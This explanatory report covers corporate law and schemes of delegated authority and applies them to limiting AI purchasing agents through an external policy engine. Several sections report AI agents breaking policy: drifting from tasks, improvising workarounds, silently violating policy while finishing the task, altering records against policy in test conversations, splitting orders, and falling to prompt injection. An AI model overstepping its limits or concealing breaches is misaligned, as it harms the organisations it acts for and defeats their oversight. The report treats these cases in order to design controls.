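A stockholder sued in 2023, and Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024) that the 18 requirements, taken together, violated section 141(a). The court reasoned that the directors managed the company only as far as Ken Moelis allowed, so "the Board is not really a board". By then he owned about 6.5% of the equity, though special shares gave him 40.4% of the votes.

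The company argued that every contract restricts a board. An exclusive supply contract, for example, stops a company from buying elsewhere. Laster replied that a court can tell a commercial deal from an arrangement about how a company governs itself, even if some cases are close. On that reasoning, the purchasing agent's three-year promise to buy cleaning products from one supplier would not violate section 141(a), although it might still be material enough to need the board's approval.

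Laster also rejected the company's argument that Moelis could only block decisions, not make them. The board could not even approve a plan without Moelis's consent, and Laster thought ordinary vetoes would have had the same effect. He quoted a law professor's remark that "the power to review is the power to decide". A company that sends nearly every act of an AI agent to one manager should expect that manager to end up running the department.

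Moelis could have obtained most of these rights lawfully by putting them in the certificate of incorporation. The Delaware General Assembly soon removed the need to do so with *Senate Bill 313* (2024), signed that July, which lets a company agree by contract with a stockholder not to take specified actions without someone's consent. The resulting section 122(18), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*, requires the company to receive something in return, and the board sets the minimum. A contract term is unenforceable if it contradicts the certificate or would be unlawful even in the certificate.

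The Bill did not free directors from their duties to the company or relax the rules on delegating authority to officers and agents, which still come from section 141(a) and the older cases. A board that handed management of its company to an AI developer under a service contract could therefore still be challenged for giving away too much authority.

The new provision was not retroactive, so the appeal continued. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the stockholder had unreasonably waited nine years to sue. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the agreement was at most voidable, since the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its certificate. The court did not decide whether the terms violated section 141(a).

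A voidable act stands unless someone successfully challenges it, and the company can ratify it (approve it afterwards). O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) point out in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* that a company cannot ratify a void act. An AI agent's log should record late approval separately from prior approval, because late approval does not cure every defect.

### Directors must still supervise

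Directors who delegate a decision must still supervise the person who takes it. The leading English case is *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999). Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than £800 million and brought down Barings, a London merchant bank, in 1995. He ran both the trading and the office that settled and recorded the trades, so he could hide his losses. His superiors in London kept sending him money without finding out why he needed it.

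The court disqualified three senior executives from acting as company directors. It held that directors may delegate and may trust their staff to a reasonable extent. But they must keep enough knowledge of the business to do their own job, and they must supervise what they have delegated. How much supervision they must give depends on the facts. Unlike Essex County Council in *Woodland*, directors are liable only for their own failures, not for every careless act by a subordinate.

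Leeson's position is a useful warning for companies that use AI agents. If an agent places orders and also writes the only record of them, a manager who checks the record is relying on the agent to report its own mistakes.

Directors must do some tasks themselves rather than only supervise them. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), directors of the Australian property group Centro had relied on managers and auditors when they approved accounts that showed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The court held that each director had to read the accounts and understand them well enough to notice such an error.

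Justice Lee relied on *Healey* in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), a case about money-laundering risks at the casino company Star Entertainment. According to Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance*, the directors argued that nobody could expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, particularly when important papers arrived minutes beforehand. The judge criticised this argument because a board can and must control the information it receives.

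The Federal Court of Australia found that Star Entertainment's former chief executive and former chief legal and risk officer breached their duties, but it dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors, according to *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). Seah and Marazita, in *ASIC v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196*, conclude that executives must escalate serious risks, while non-executives may rely on management if they question what it tells them. ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* records that the two executives were later disqualified and fined.

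A schedule of reserved matters depends on people below the board reporting those matters to it. If an AI agent decides which incidents reach a manager, it also affects which ones can reach the directors, who can't question a risk they never hear about.

Directors may use AI to help them read board papers. Petrin quotes the *Bekier* judgment's statement that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". In Delaware, section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Petrin thinks such provisions don't cover AI tools. If so, a director who relies on a finance director's report has more protection than one who relies on a chatbot's summary of it, even if the summary is accurate.

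### When nobody asks the board

A company's deal often stands even if staff or directors made it without the board approval required for a reserved matter, because the law protects outsiders who could not have known the company's internal rules. A public decision made by the wrong official is less likely to stand.

Section 40 of the Companies Act 2006 protects anyone who deals with a UK company in good faith by treating the directors' power to bind the company, or to authorise others to do so, as free of any limit in the company's constitution. The outsider does not have to check for limits, and the law presumes good faith. Knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers does not by itself prove bad faith. Insiders have less protection, because a company can usually cancel a deal that exceeds the directors' powers if it was made with one of its own directors.

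But the constitution consists mainly of the articles and certain shareholder resolutions and agreements, so a schedule that the board adopted for itself is probably not part of it. Section 40 also concerns directors' powers, so it may not help a supplier who dealt with a buyer whom the board never authorised. That supplier would have to rely on apparent authority, which does not protect someone who knew about the limit.

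Suppose the purchasing agent accepts the three-year cleaning deal without sending it to the board. The supplier has received orders from the same system for years and has never seen the schedule. Petrin doubts that an AI system can have apparent authority, partly because it is not a person. A court could still hold the company to the deal on the simpler ground that the company set up the system to place orders and the supplier reasonably believed this order was genuine.

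German law protects outsiders more directly, because a company cannot limit its management board's power to represent it in dealings with them. A contract signed without the supervisory board's consent therefore normally still binds the company. Delaware's section 124 prevents anyone from undoing a company's act merely because the company lacked the power to do it. A stockholder can still ask a court to stop the act, and the company can sue the officers responsible.

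UK shareholders can also ask a court to stop directors from exceeding their powers, but not once the company is legally obliged to go ahead. After that, the company can try to recover its loss from any director who broke the rules. It can't make that claim against an AI agent, so a policy engine needs to catch the cleaning contract before the agent accepts it.

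## How do schedules of delegated authority limit what staff may commit?

Staff below board level decide on most of a company's purchases. A schedule of delegated authority, which many public bodies call a scheme of delegation, determines who may approve what.

The NHS Business Services Authority (NHSBSA), which runs the NHS pension scheme among other things, publishes one. Its board approved the current *Scheme of Delegation* (Maving, 2026) on 14 May 2026. The scheme gives the limits for awarding contracts, and NHSBSA's *Standing Financial Instructions* (2026) give those for selling assets other than property:

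| Role | Awarding a contract | Selling assets |
|---|---|---|
| Budget holder | Up to £10,000 | – |
| Head of commercial services | Up to £250,000 | – |
| Chief finance officer | Up to £1 million | Up to £500,000 |
| Chief executive | Up to £3 million | Up to £1 million |
| Board | Over £3 million | Over £1 million (over £5 million, the health department authorises the sale) |

Approval limits depend on the type of commitment as well as the amount. The chief finance officer can approve an £800,000 contract but not the sale of £800,000 worth of equipment. The head of commercial services can approve a £12,000 contract if suppliers have competed for it, but the chief executive or chief finance officer must normally agree in writing before staff skip the competition. In each example, an AI agent that checked only the amount would send both requests to the same person.

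Some contracts below £3 million may also go to the board. They include any that NHSBSA classes as "Gold", any that the chief finance officer considers novel or contentious, and any that the board picks from a quarterly report on planned purchases. The quarterly report lets the board pick out a purchase that staff did not think to refer to it, and it would be worth copying for AI agents. A manager could ask a purchasing agent for a similar list of what it expects to buy next month.

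### Passing authority down

Under Glasgow Caledonian University's *Delegated Authority & Contracts Policy* (2026), the Principal, who runs the university, can give each member of the executive team an authority limit of up to £250,000. Executive team members can then give deans and directors one of five fixed limits: £250,000, £50,000, £25,000, £10,000 or £5,000. Deans can do the same for their own staff. Under the University of Edinburgh's *Delegated Authority Schedule*, nobody can pass on a higher limit than their own, and people who delegate keep overall responsibility.

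GCU's limits apply to each transaction, so delegating them can multiply the total that staff can commit. If a dean with a £50,000 limit gives ten members of staff the same limit, the ten can together commit £500,000 with one transaction each, without anyone exceeding their authority. In a university, the dean's budget is the main protection against this. An AI agent that can create other agents could multiply its authority much faster, so its sub-agents should share one running total with it instead of each getting a separate limit.

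A schedule may also require several people to agree. The University of Dundee's schedule joins some approvers with AND, meaning all must approve, and others with OR, meaning any one can. Software can apply both rules directly.

Some authority is temporary. At GCU, a line manager can arrange holiday cover of less than a month by email, but longer cover needs a form. The email or form must state how long the change lasts. No change to anyone's limit takes effect until the finance department has acknowledged it. This rule is sensible for increases, but someone who should have lost their authority keeps it until the finance department acts, and an organisation that wants to stop a malfunctioning AI agent can't wait that long.

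GCU's limits for settling claims by staff have a gap. The University Secretary can approve up to £10,000 and the Principal up to £50,000, while a committee handles claims of £100,000 or more, so nobody has authority over a claim for £75,000. A person would presumably take it to the committee, but software needs an explicit rule.

*Annex D* (Brittain, 2026), a letter from a government finance director, sets out what the NHS Counter Fraud Authority may spend without asking the health department or the Treasury. If the letter gives no figure for something, the limit is zero. The authority must report its spending every month, and the department reviews the limits every year and can reduce or withdraw them.

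### How staff get round a limit

One way round a limit is to make a commitment look smaller than it is. NHSBSA therefore counts everything a contract could commit it to pay over its whole life, including options, extensions and start-up costs. Suppose a team wants software that costs £4,000 a year for three years, with an option to extend for two more years and a £2,000 set-up fee. The first year's bill is £6,000, which a budget holder could approve. But the total value is:

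(5 × £4,000) + £2,000 = £22,000

The contract therefore has to go to the head of commercial services.

Organisations also differ on whether VAT counts towards an approval limit. NHSBSA excludes it, so a budget holder there can approve £9,000 of goods. GCU includes it, so with VAT at 20% the same goods count as £10,800, and someone with a £10,000 limit can't approve them. A policy engine that uses the wrong price will make mistakes that are hard to notice, because they affect only purchases close to a limit.

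*Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026) explains further UK Treasury rules for government departments. If a contract lets a department choose how much to buy, the department must count the most it could spend against its limit. If two limits apply, it must use the lower one. If the cost of an approved project rises above the limit, the department must get consent for the whole cost, including what it has already spent. If the last rule applied to the purchasing agent, the manager who receives its fifth toner order would be approving the whole month's spending with the supplier, not just that order.

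Staff can also get round a limit by splitting one purchase into several. NHSBSA forbids this, and doing it deliberately is a disciplinary offence. But it also reminds staff that procurement law requires public bodies to divide contracts into lots where possible. Whether a split is misconduct therefore depends on the reason for it. Software can't determine the reason, but it doesn't need to if it adds up all the lots before choosing an approver.

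Adding up orders matters more for AI agents than for staff, because the threat of discipline does not affect agents, and an agent trying to finish quickly may settle on small orders simply because they go through faster. Totals for each supplier would not reveal a purchase split between several suppliers, so the engine should also keep totals for each project or type of goods.

A third precaution is to separate the person who asks from the person who approves. Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust's *Standing Financial Instructions* (2026) require its finance systems to include "separation of duties". At GCU, senior staff can't approve their own expenses. Another member of the executive team can approve a colleague's claim up to £1,000, and the Principal can approve one up to £10,000. For the Principal's own claims, a member of the executive team approves those under £1,000, and the chair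 of the governing body or its finance committee approves larger ones. Software can easily check that the two names differ, but not whether an executive would feel able to refuse the Principal's claim.

If one AI agent requests a purchase and another running on the same model approves it, the approval may not be a separate judgement, because both agents may overlook the same problem. If an agent approves a purchase with a manager's login, the record will show the manager's approval even though the manager never saw the request. Each agent therefore needs its own identity in the system, and no agent should be able to use an approver's.

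### Three words that override the limit

The University of Surrey's *Scheme of Delegation* (2025) acknowledges that a transaction's value is not always a reliable guide to its risk. The Treasury deals with this by requiring departments to get its consent for any spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive", however small the amount.

Formally, departments need Treasury consent for everything they spend. They once had to get it for every item, but the Treasury now gives each department limits below which it can spend without asking. Those limits never cover the three excepted categories:

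- **Novel** spending is new for the organisation concerned. Buying military equipment is routine for the Ministry of Defence but would be novel for the Department for Transport.
- **Contentious** spending includes anything with a significant legal risk or a high risk of fraud, and anything that people may see as rewarding failure.
- **Repercussive** spending creates costs or expectations elsewhere in the public sector. For example, if one department improves its employment terms, staff in similar jobs elsewhere may ask for the same.

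The department's accounting officer, its most senior official, must recognise such cases and answer to Parliament for the judgement. If auditors later disagree, the Treasury may approve the spending retrospectively, but only if it would have agreed beforehand and the department is taking steps to prevent a repeat. If a statute requires Treasury consent, late consent can't make the spending lawful.

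Software could check part of the test for novelty. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Public Finance Manual* treats any activity that the public body has not undertaken before as potentially novel, and software could search past records for that. But it would need a sensible list of activities, or it would flag buying a new brand of toner as a new activity. Repercussions are harder to check because they depend on what other people will come to expect, and there may be no record of that.

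The Treasury has turned some of the judgement into criteria. Under its *Delegated Authority Guidance* (2026), a department can pay compensation within its normal limit if, among other things, lawyers estimate its chance of successfully contesting liability at 50% or less and the payment is no more than a court would most likely award. A policy engine could check both figures once a lawyer had entered them. However, the last criterion is that the case must not be novel, contentious or repercussive "for some other reason", and somebody still has to judge whether it is.

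The guidance's rules for payments slightly outside the terms of a statutory scheme would suit AI agents better. The first payment of each kind needs the Treasury's consent, unless the Treasury has agreed a framework for such payments. After that, the department can make payments that strictly follow a documented precedent if it immediately notifies the Treasury and supplies the precedent. If the Treasury disagrees that the cases match, the department needs retrospective approval. A company could similarly require a manager to approve an agent's first exclusive supply contract, then let the agent accept later ones on the same terms if it notifies the manager each time.

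Requiring too many approvals can delay work. According to the Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025), the housing ministry's limit for day-to-day spending was so low in 2023–24 that 94% of its activity needed Treasury approval, which often added six weeks or more. In 2024 the Cabinet Office received 246 requests to hire temporary staff at more than £1,000 a day and approved them all. The Office for Value for Money takes this as evidence that departments were already making these decisions well. The figures don't include weak requests that departments dropped because they would have had to ask, so the control may have had more effect than the approvals suggest. But it is hard to justify if its only visible result is delay. The government decided to raise most departments' limits for 2026–27, and HM Treasury's *Reforms to the spending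 control and accountability framework* (2026) instructed departments to implement the changes in April 2026.

### The contracting officer's warrant

In the US federal government, the power to sign contracts belongs mainly to contracting officers. Each has a written certificate of appointment, usually called a warrant, which states any special limits on their authority, such as a maximum contract value.

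Suppliers have good reason to check the warrant, because apparent authority generally does not bind the federal government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the government insurer's local representatives told Idaho farmers that it would cover their wheat, although a regulation excluded most of it. Drought destroyed the crop, and the US Supreme Court held that the farmers bore the risk that the representatives lacked authority.

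Private organisations can issue a similar document. Fairleigh Dickinson University's *Delegation of Authority Letter* (2022) has blanks for the maximum contract value, the kinds of contract and the start date, and it prohibits sub-delegation. It has no end date, so the authority lasts until the person who gave it changes or revokes it. A company could send suppliers a statement of its AI agent's limits, which would make it hard for suppliers to argue later that the agent had apparent authority to exceed them.

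### When the law requires software to enforce the limit

Most organisations can choose whether software enforces their limits, but American stockbrokers often can't. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5. It applies to brokers and dealers with market access, meaning they can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system.

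A broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and must have controls designed to block orders that exceed these limits. The controls must also catch orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff explain that a broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person may check it manually. If executing the trade involves any electronic system, the broker must use automated checks before the order enters the market.

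The rule requires the broker to set the thresholds itself, using business judgement, and to justify them and keep them under review. People therefore exercise that judgement in advance, and the software only has to compare each order with a number.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires a broker to keep its risk controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A broker can use another firm's software if that firm is independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. But only the broker can adjust the thresholds, and it can't delegate that power to a sister company. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. A company that uses AI agents could reasonably apply the same principle by preventing an agent's supplier from changing the agent's spending limits, much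 as a Delaware board can't let its delegate change the limits on a share issue.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the failure.

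The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

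When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server switched Power Peg back on. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending small orders after it had filled the customers' orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

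Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but had not connected that limit to any automated control that could stop the router. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second.

Knight relied on people to watch a monitoring screen. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the screen did not show the limits, so staff had to know them already. The screen also gave no automatic alerts, and heavy trading delayed its figures. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

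Knight also had several checks in the wrong place. They covered customers' orders before these reached the router, and there was nothing wrong with the 212 orders. Knight had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out, such as comparing them with the orders that had come in. Checking the size of each outgoing order might also have missed the problem, because the router's normal job was to split orders into smaller ones. Like a buyer who splits a contract, it could build up an enormous total from orders that looked ordinary individually.

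The SEC found that Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5 by failing to put adequate controls at the point just before orders reached the market or connect its capital thresholds to order entry. It also criticised Knight's written procedures and reviews. The chief executive's certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

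An automatic stop at $2 million might have been a nuisance on ordinary days, because the account also held trades from other sources. But Knight could have set a much higher limit and still avoided most of the damage, since at the same steady rate the positions would have reached $100 million in about 40 seconds. The exact limit mattered less than whether it would block further orders. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them.

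A purchasing agent's £20,000 monthly limit per supplier would be just as useless if it existed only in a policy document, or on a screen that a manager checked after the agent had placed its orders. The running total also has to be up to date. Knight's position limits for its trading groups did not count outstanding orders. If the purchasing company counts only paid invoices, the agent could place a year's worth of toner orders in one morning before the total changed. The policy engine should therefore add each order to the total as soon as it permits the order.

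## How can these rules be written so that software can check them?

The purchasing company's limits fit in a four-row table that a new manager could apply after one reading. A program could not check even the first order, because the table does not specify which records hold the 30-day total or what to do if those records are missing. Writing the rules for software mostly means answering such questions in advance.

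People have been turning statutes into programs for decades. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program. Given facts about a person's birth and parents, the program could work out whether that person was a British citizen. It only advised its user, whereas a policy engine must be able to stop an AI agent's order before it reaches the supplier.

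### Why the check belongs outside the model

The easiest way to impose a limit is to put it in the agent's instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and advises against it wherever a firmer mechanism exists, because instructions influence a model's behavior but don't guarantee it.

Models sometimes go beyond their authorised task even when nobody is attacking them. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, write that an agent on a long task may drift from its goal, misread a result or improvise a workaround that the user never intended. Attackers make this worse through prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. *NOMOS* (2026) describes agents that complete the task while silently violating the policy, so a manager who checks only that the toner arrived would not notice the breach.

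*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in simulated customer-service conversations for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Without an outside check, the models changed records in ways the formal policy forbade at least 33 times, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. At that rate, about 2%, an agent handling 500 requests a month would break the policy in about ten of them.

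The models were fairly small, so the best current ones may do better. But size was not a reliable protection. In a separate test, 46.7% of direct attacks succeeded against the smallest model, 74.4% against one about eleven times its size and 40.3% against the largest. A check outside the model applies the same limit whatever the model's size.

### From proposal to answer

The policy engine intercepts each proposed order before it reaches the ordering system, then permits it, refuses it or refers it to a named person. It bases this decision on facts in the company's records, each in a fixed form such as a date, a supplier number or an amount in pounds. If it permits the order, it logs the permission before the order goes out and the outcome afterwards.

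The engine should not treat the agent's own statements as evidence. If the agent writes that the manager has approved an order, the engine has to check for the approval in a register that the agent cannot edit. The engine can use the price in the order, however, because that is the amount the company would be committing, as long as the ordering system will not pay a larger invoice.

If a fact is missing, the engine should refuse. This is easy to get wrong when a rule contains a "not". Suppose a rule permits orders from any supplier that is not on a list of banned firms. If the list fails to load, a careless program will find no match and permit the order. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by treating "false" and "error" as different results. Their engine allows a call only when:

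(at least one permission applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no relevant fact produces an error)

The drawback is that a fault in the accounts system stops every order. A company could send orders to the manager during a fault, but the manager wouldn't know the 30-day total either.

### The purchasing rules in code

The following pseudocode covers orders placed by the purchasing agent. Lines in capitals are the engine's answers.

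```
Role limits:  manager            £100,000
              finance director   £1,000,000
              board              no limit

check(order, agent)

  grant = the agent's entry in the register of grants
  spent = all sums paid, ordered or reserved with this supplier
          in the last 30 days under the same original grant

  if grant, spent or any field of the order is missing or malformed
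      REFUSE
  if the requested action is not "place purchase order"
      REFUSE
  if today is later than grant.expiry
      REFUSE

  total = spent + order.price

  if order.terms = "standard"
     and order.price <= grant.per_order        (here £5,000)
     and total <= grant.per_supplier           (here £20,000)
      reserve order.price
      PERMIT

  approver = lowest role whose limit is at least total
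  if order.terms is not "standard" and approver = manager
      approver = finance director

  if the register holds an approval that
       covers this exact order,
       comes from a human in the approver's role or a higher one,
       does not come from whoever requested the order,
       and is unused and not withdrawn
      mark the approval as used
      reserve order.price
      PERMIT

  ASK approver
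```

Suppose the agent places five orders of £4,900 with one supplier in March:

| Date | Price | Already committed | New total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | £4,900 | £0 | £4,900 | Permit |
| 7 March | £4,900 | £4,900 | £9,800 | Permit |
| 13 March | £4,900 | £9,800 | £14,700 | Permit |
| 19 March | £4,900 | £14,700 | £19,600 | Permit |
| 25 March | £4,900 | £19,600 | £24,500 | Ask the manager |

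All five orders are below the £5,000 limit, so a check on price alone would have permitted them. On 25 March the total passes £20,000 and the engine skips the first PERMIT. The manager is the lowest role with a limit of at least £24,500, and the register holds no approval, so the engine sends the manager a request for approval.

The code also specifies what the manager approves, which the table left open. The manager must have enough authority for the whole £24,500, but approves only the one order. If the manager agrees, the agent resubmits the order and the engine finds the approval. After that, every order from this supplier, however small, goes to the manager until the first order drops out of the 30-day window on 31 March. The agent can then order up to £400 more without approval. If the company wants an approval to reset the total, it has to write that rule itself.

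Two orders that arrive together could still exceed the limit. If the engine checks the fourth and fifth orders when £14,700 is already committed, it calculates a total of £19,600 for each and passes both, and the company has spent £24,500. The engine must therefore read the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step. If the ordering system fails to reply, nobody can be sure whether the order went through. In that case, Sankar and colleagues keep the reservation and do not retry the order automatically.

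The test for "standard" terms is a crude substitute for the board's rule on "material" contracts. Under this test, the three-year promise to buy cleaning products from one supplier would go to the finance director, who could decide whether the board must see it.

An engine that refuses an order can also report which rule the order broke. When Sankar and colleagues did this, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, because agents repeated fewer of them. They also built a search for similar calls that the policy would allow. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the search can reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40. It found an allowed alternative for 88 of the 252 refusals that an edit could have fixed. They ran the search only after the tests, so no agent received its suggestions. In the purchasing example, it might cut the fifth order to £400. That would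 teach an agent to stay just under a limit, which is harmless only if the engine keeps a running total.

### Approvals, sub-agents and changes to the limits

An approval should cover one exact act. Sankar and colleagues tie each approval to the details the person saw and to the state of the relevant records, and let the agent use it only once. If the agent changes the supplier on an order after it is approved, the approval no longer matches. The approval can also lapse if someone changes the supplier's bank details in the company's records, which helps protect against fraud. But if a company ties approvals to too many records, managers will have to approve the same order again whenever something irrelevant changes.

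The purchasing agent may ask the engine for one other thing, which is to create a sub-agent. A separate check permits this only if every line is true:

```
child.per_order     <=  parent.per_order
child.per_supplier  <=  parent.per_supplier
child.expiry        <=  parent.expiry
0 <= child.depth    <   parent.depth
child and parent share one running total
```

Depth is the number of further times someone may pass the authority on. An agent with a depth of 1 can create sub-agents with a depth of 0, which cannot create sub-agents of their own.

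The agent cannot amend the schedule, because the engine refuses every other kind of request. People will still need to change the limits, and software can help by distinguishing changes that narrow an agent's authority from those that widen it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write *A*(*P*) for the set of all calls that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing when:

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

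A solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. Suppose the old policy allows orders up to £5,000 from approved suppliers, and the new one allows orders up to £3,000 from anyone. The limit is lower, but the solver would find a £10 order from an unapproved supplier, so the change needs approval.

Shi and colleagues apply narrowings automatically, so an organisation could restrict a malfunctioning agent without delay.

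*Trident* (2026) describes a system that adds a root policy, which an administrator writes and neither the agent nor its user can amend. If the root policy caps payments at $5,000 and allows them only to vendors on file, the user cannot authorise a payment of $6,000 or a payment to anyone else. A company could put its reserved matters in the root policy, so that a manager who clicks "approve" too readily still can't take a decision that belongs to the board.

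### What can be proved in advance

Testing the code on a thousand orders would show only that it handled those orders correctly, but a proof can cover every possible order. For example, the company may want proof that the agent can never take its spending with a supplier above £1 million in 30 days without the board's approval.

The code permits an order in only two places. The first requires a total of no more than £20,000. The second requires approval from the lowest role whose limit covers the total, and above £1 million only the board qualifies. The engine therefore permits an order that takes the total above £1 million only if the board has approved it.

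Similar arguments establish that:

- the orders that the agent places without approval never exceed £20,000 with one supplier in any 30 days
- no sub-agent has a higher limit than the original agent, however long the chain
- nobody can use one approval for two orders
- no sequence of permitted acts raises the agent's limits.

For larger sets of rules, a computer can check the proof. Sankar and colleagues wrote their policies in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and proved that their engine allows a call only if the call satisfies the policy's formal meaning. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system that puts a revised set of rules into use only after a solver finds no case that breaks its security conditions.

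*Trident* proves a limit on how far outsiders can influence an agent. In its design, the model that plans the agent's acts never reads untrusted text. It can send another model questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains an invoice, and each yes-or-no answer uses one bit of a budget. Refusals and failed queries use a second budget, because an attacker may be able to cause them. If the two budgets are *β* and *σ* bits, someone who controls the email can choose among at most 2^(*β*+*σ*) courses of action. A total of three bits allows at most eight courses of action, and every act in each one must still pass the root policy.

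These proofs depend on assumptions about the world outside the code. One is that every act with consequences passes through the engine. If the agent can also use a website where the company has saved its payment card, the proof doesn't apply to purchases there. An agent with an email account could also promise a supplier exclusivity without placing an order.

The recorded facts must also be true. If one supplier has two account numbers, the engine will keep two totals for it. *VEPA* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantees begin only after a language model has turned an interaction into typed facts, and that the model may make mistakes. Sankar and colleagues' proof does not cover how a conversation becomes a record of consent. In their tests, a model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

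Finally, the code must express what the company meant. Sankar and colleagues had an AI tool draft the formal policies and then corrected them by hand, and their proofs would not reveal a mistake in that work. With the engine running and giving feedback, no call broke the formal policy, but a judge model still flagged 6.5% of conversations as breaking the written one. Some of these flags were errors, and others involved requirements missing from the formal policy.

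### Delegation envelopes

Most of the purchasing rules compare one recorded number with another. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, published in April, try to cover less tidy requests. Their delegation envelope is the set of acts that an organisation has authorised in advance. An act *a* is inside the envelope when four predicates (statements that are either true or false) all hold:

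*D* = { *a* : *σ*(*a*) ∧ *ε*(*a*) ∧ *π*(*a*) ∧ *ι*(*a*) }

Their example is an agent that rebooks a business trip because a meeting has moved:

| Predicate | What must be true | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic, *σ* | The act is what the user asked for | The flight arrives before the meeting |
| Evidentiary, *ε* | The agent relied on acceptable evidence | The seat data is less than 15 minutes old |
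| Procedural, *π* | The agent used an approved method | It checked the travel policy first and can release a held fare |
| Institutional, *ι* | The agent has the authority | The trip is domestic, in the same cabin, and costs at most 200 more |

The agent may act inside the envelope and must ask at its boundary. Outside it, the agent must escalate or do nothing.

Software often cannot be certain that a predicate holds, particularly the semantic one. Armesto and Kolb therefore also define a version based on probability. If *R*(*a*) is the severity of an act, the agent may perform it when:

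Pr(*σ* ∧ *ε* ∧ *π* ∧ *ι*) ≥ *α*(*R*(*a*))

The threshold *α* never falls as severity rises, so a more serious act needs at least as much confidence.

Suppose the agent finds a suitable flight for 180 more, and the software puts the probabilities of the four predicates at 98%, 99%, 99% and 97% (the numbers are invented). If they are independent, the probability that all four hold is:

0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.93

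The organisation requires 90% for holding a fare, which the agent can undo, and 99% for buying a non-refundable ticket. The agent may therefore hold the fare but must ask before buying the ticket.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, because an agent that has misunderstood the request will probably also look for the wrong evidence. The four chances of failure add up to 7%, so even without independence the probability that everything holds is at least 93%. It is at most 97%, the lowest of the four individual probabilities. The assumption makes no difference here because that whole range is between the two thresholds.

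The larger problem is that the agent's own model may supply the probabilities. The check then depends partly on that model, and an overconfident agent will pass. Even with accurate estimates, acts that only just reach a 90% threshold will be unauthorised one time in ten. A company would do better to settle questions of authority from its records and use probabilities only to judge whether the agent has understood the request.

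Armesto and Kolb also point out that a series of acts can be forbidden even if each act is allowed. An organisation may let someone draft payments and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover cumulative risk as well as separation of duties. The running total in the purchasing code is a simple example. Their paper is a framework and research agenda with no empirical evaluation, so nobody yet knows whether envelopes of this kind reduce unauthorised acts.

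### Policy languages and their test results

Companies can write many of these rules in an existing policy language. In Cedar, which Amazon Web Services developed, each rule permits or forbids a party's action on a resource. A prohibition overrides any permission, and Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny" and does not store earlier requests, so other software would have to supply the 30-day total and ask the manager about some denied requests.

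Writing the rules by hand takes time. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses language models to draft and criticise Cedar policies based on an agent's instructions and the organisation's written policies. On a medical benchmark, the generated rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules did. Somebody still has to check that each rule is right.

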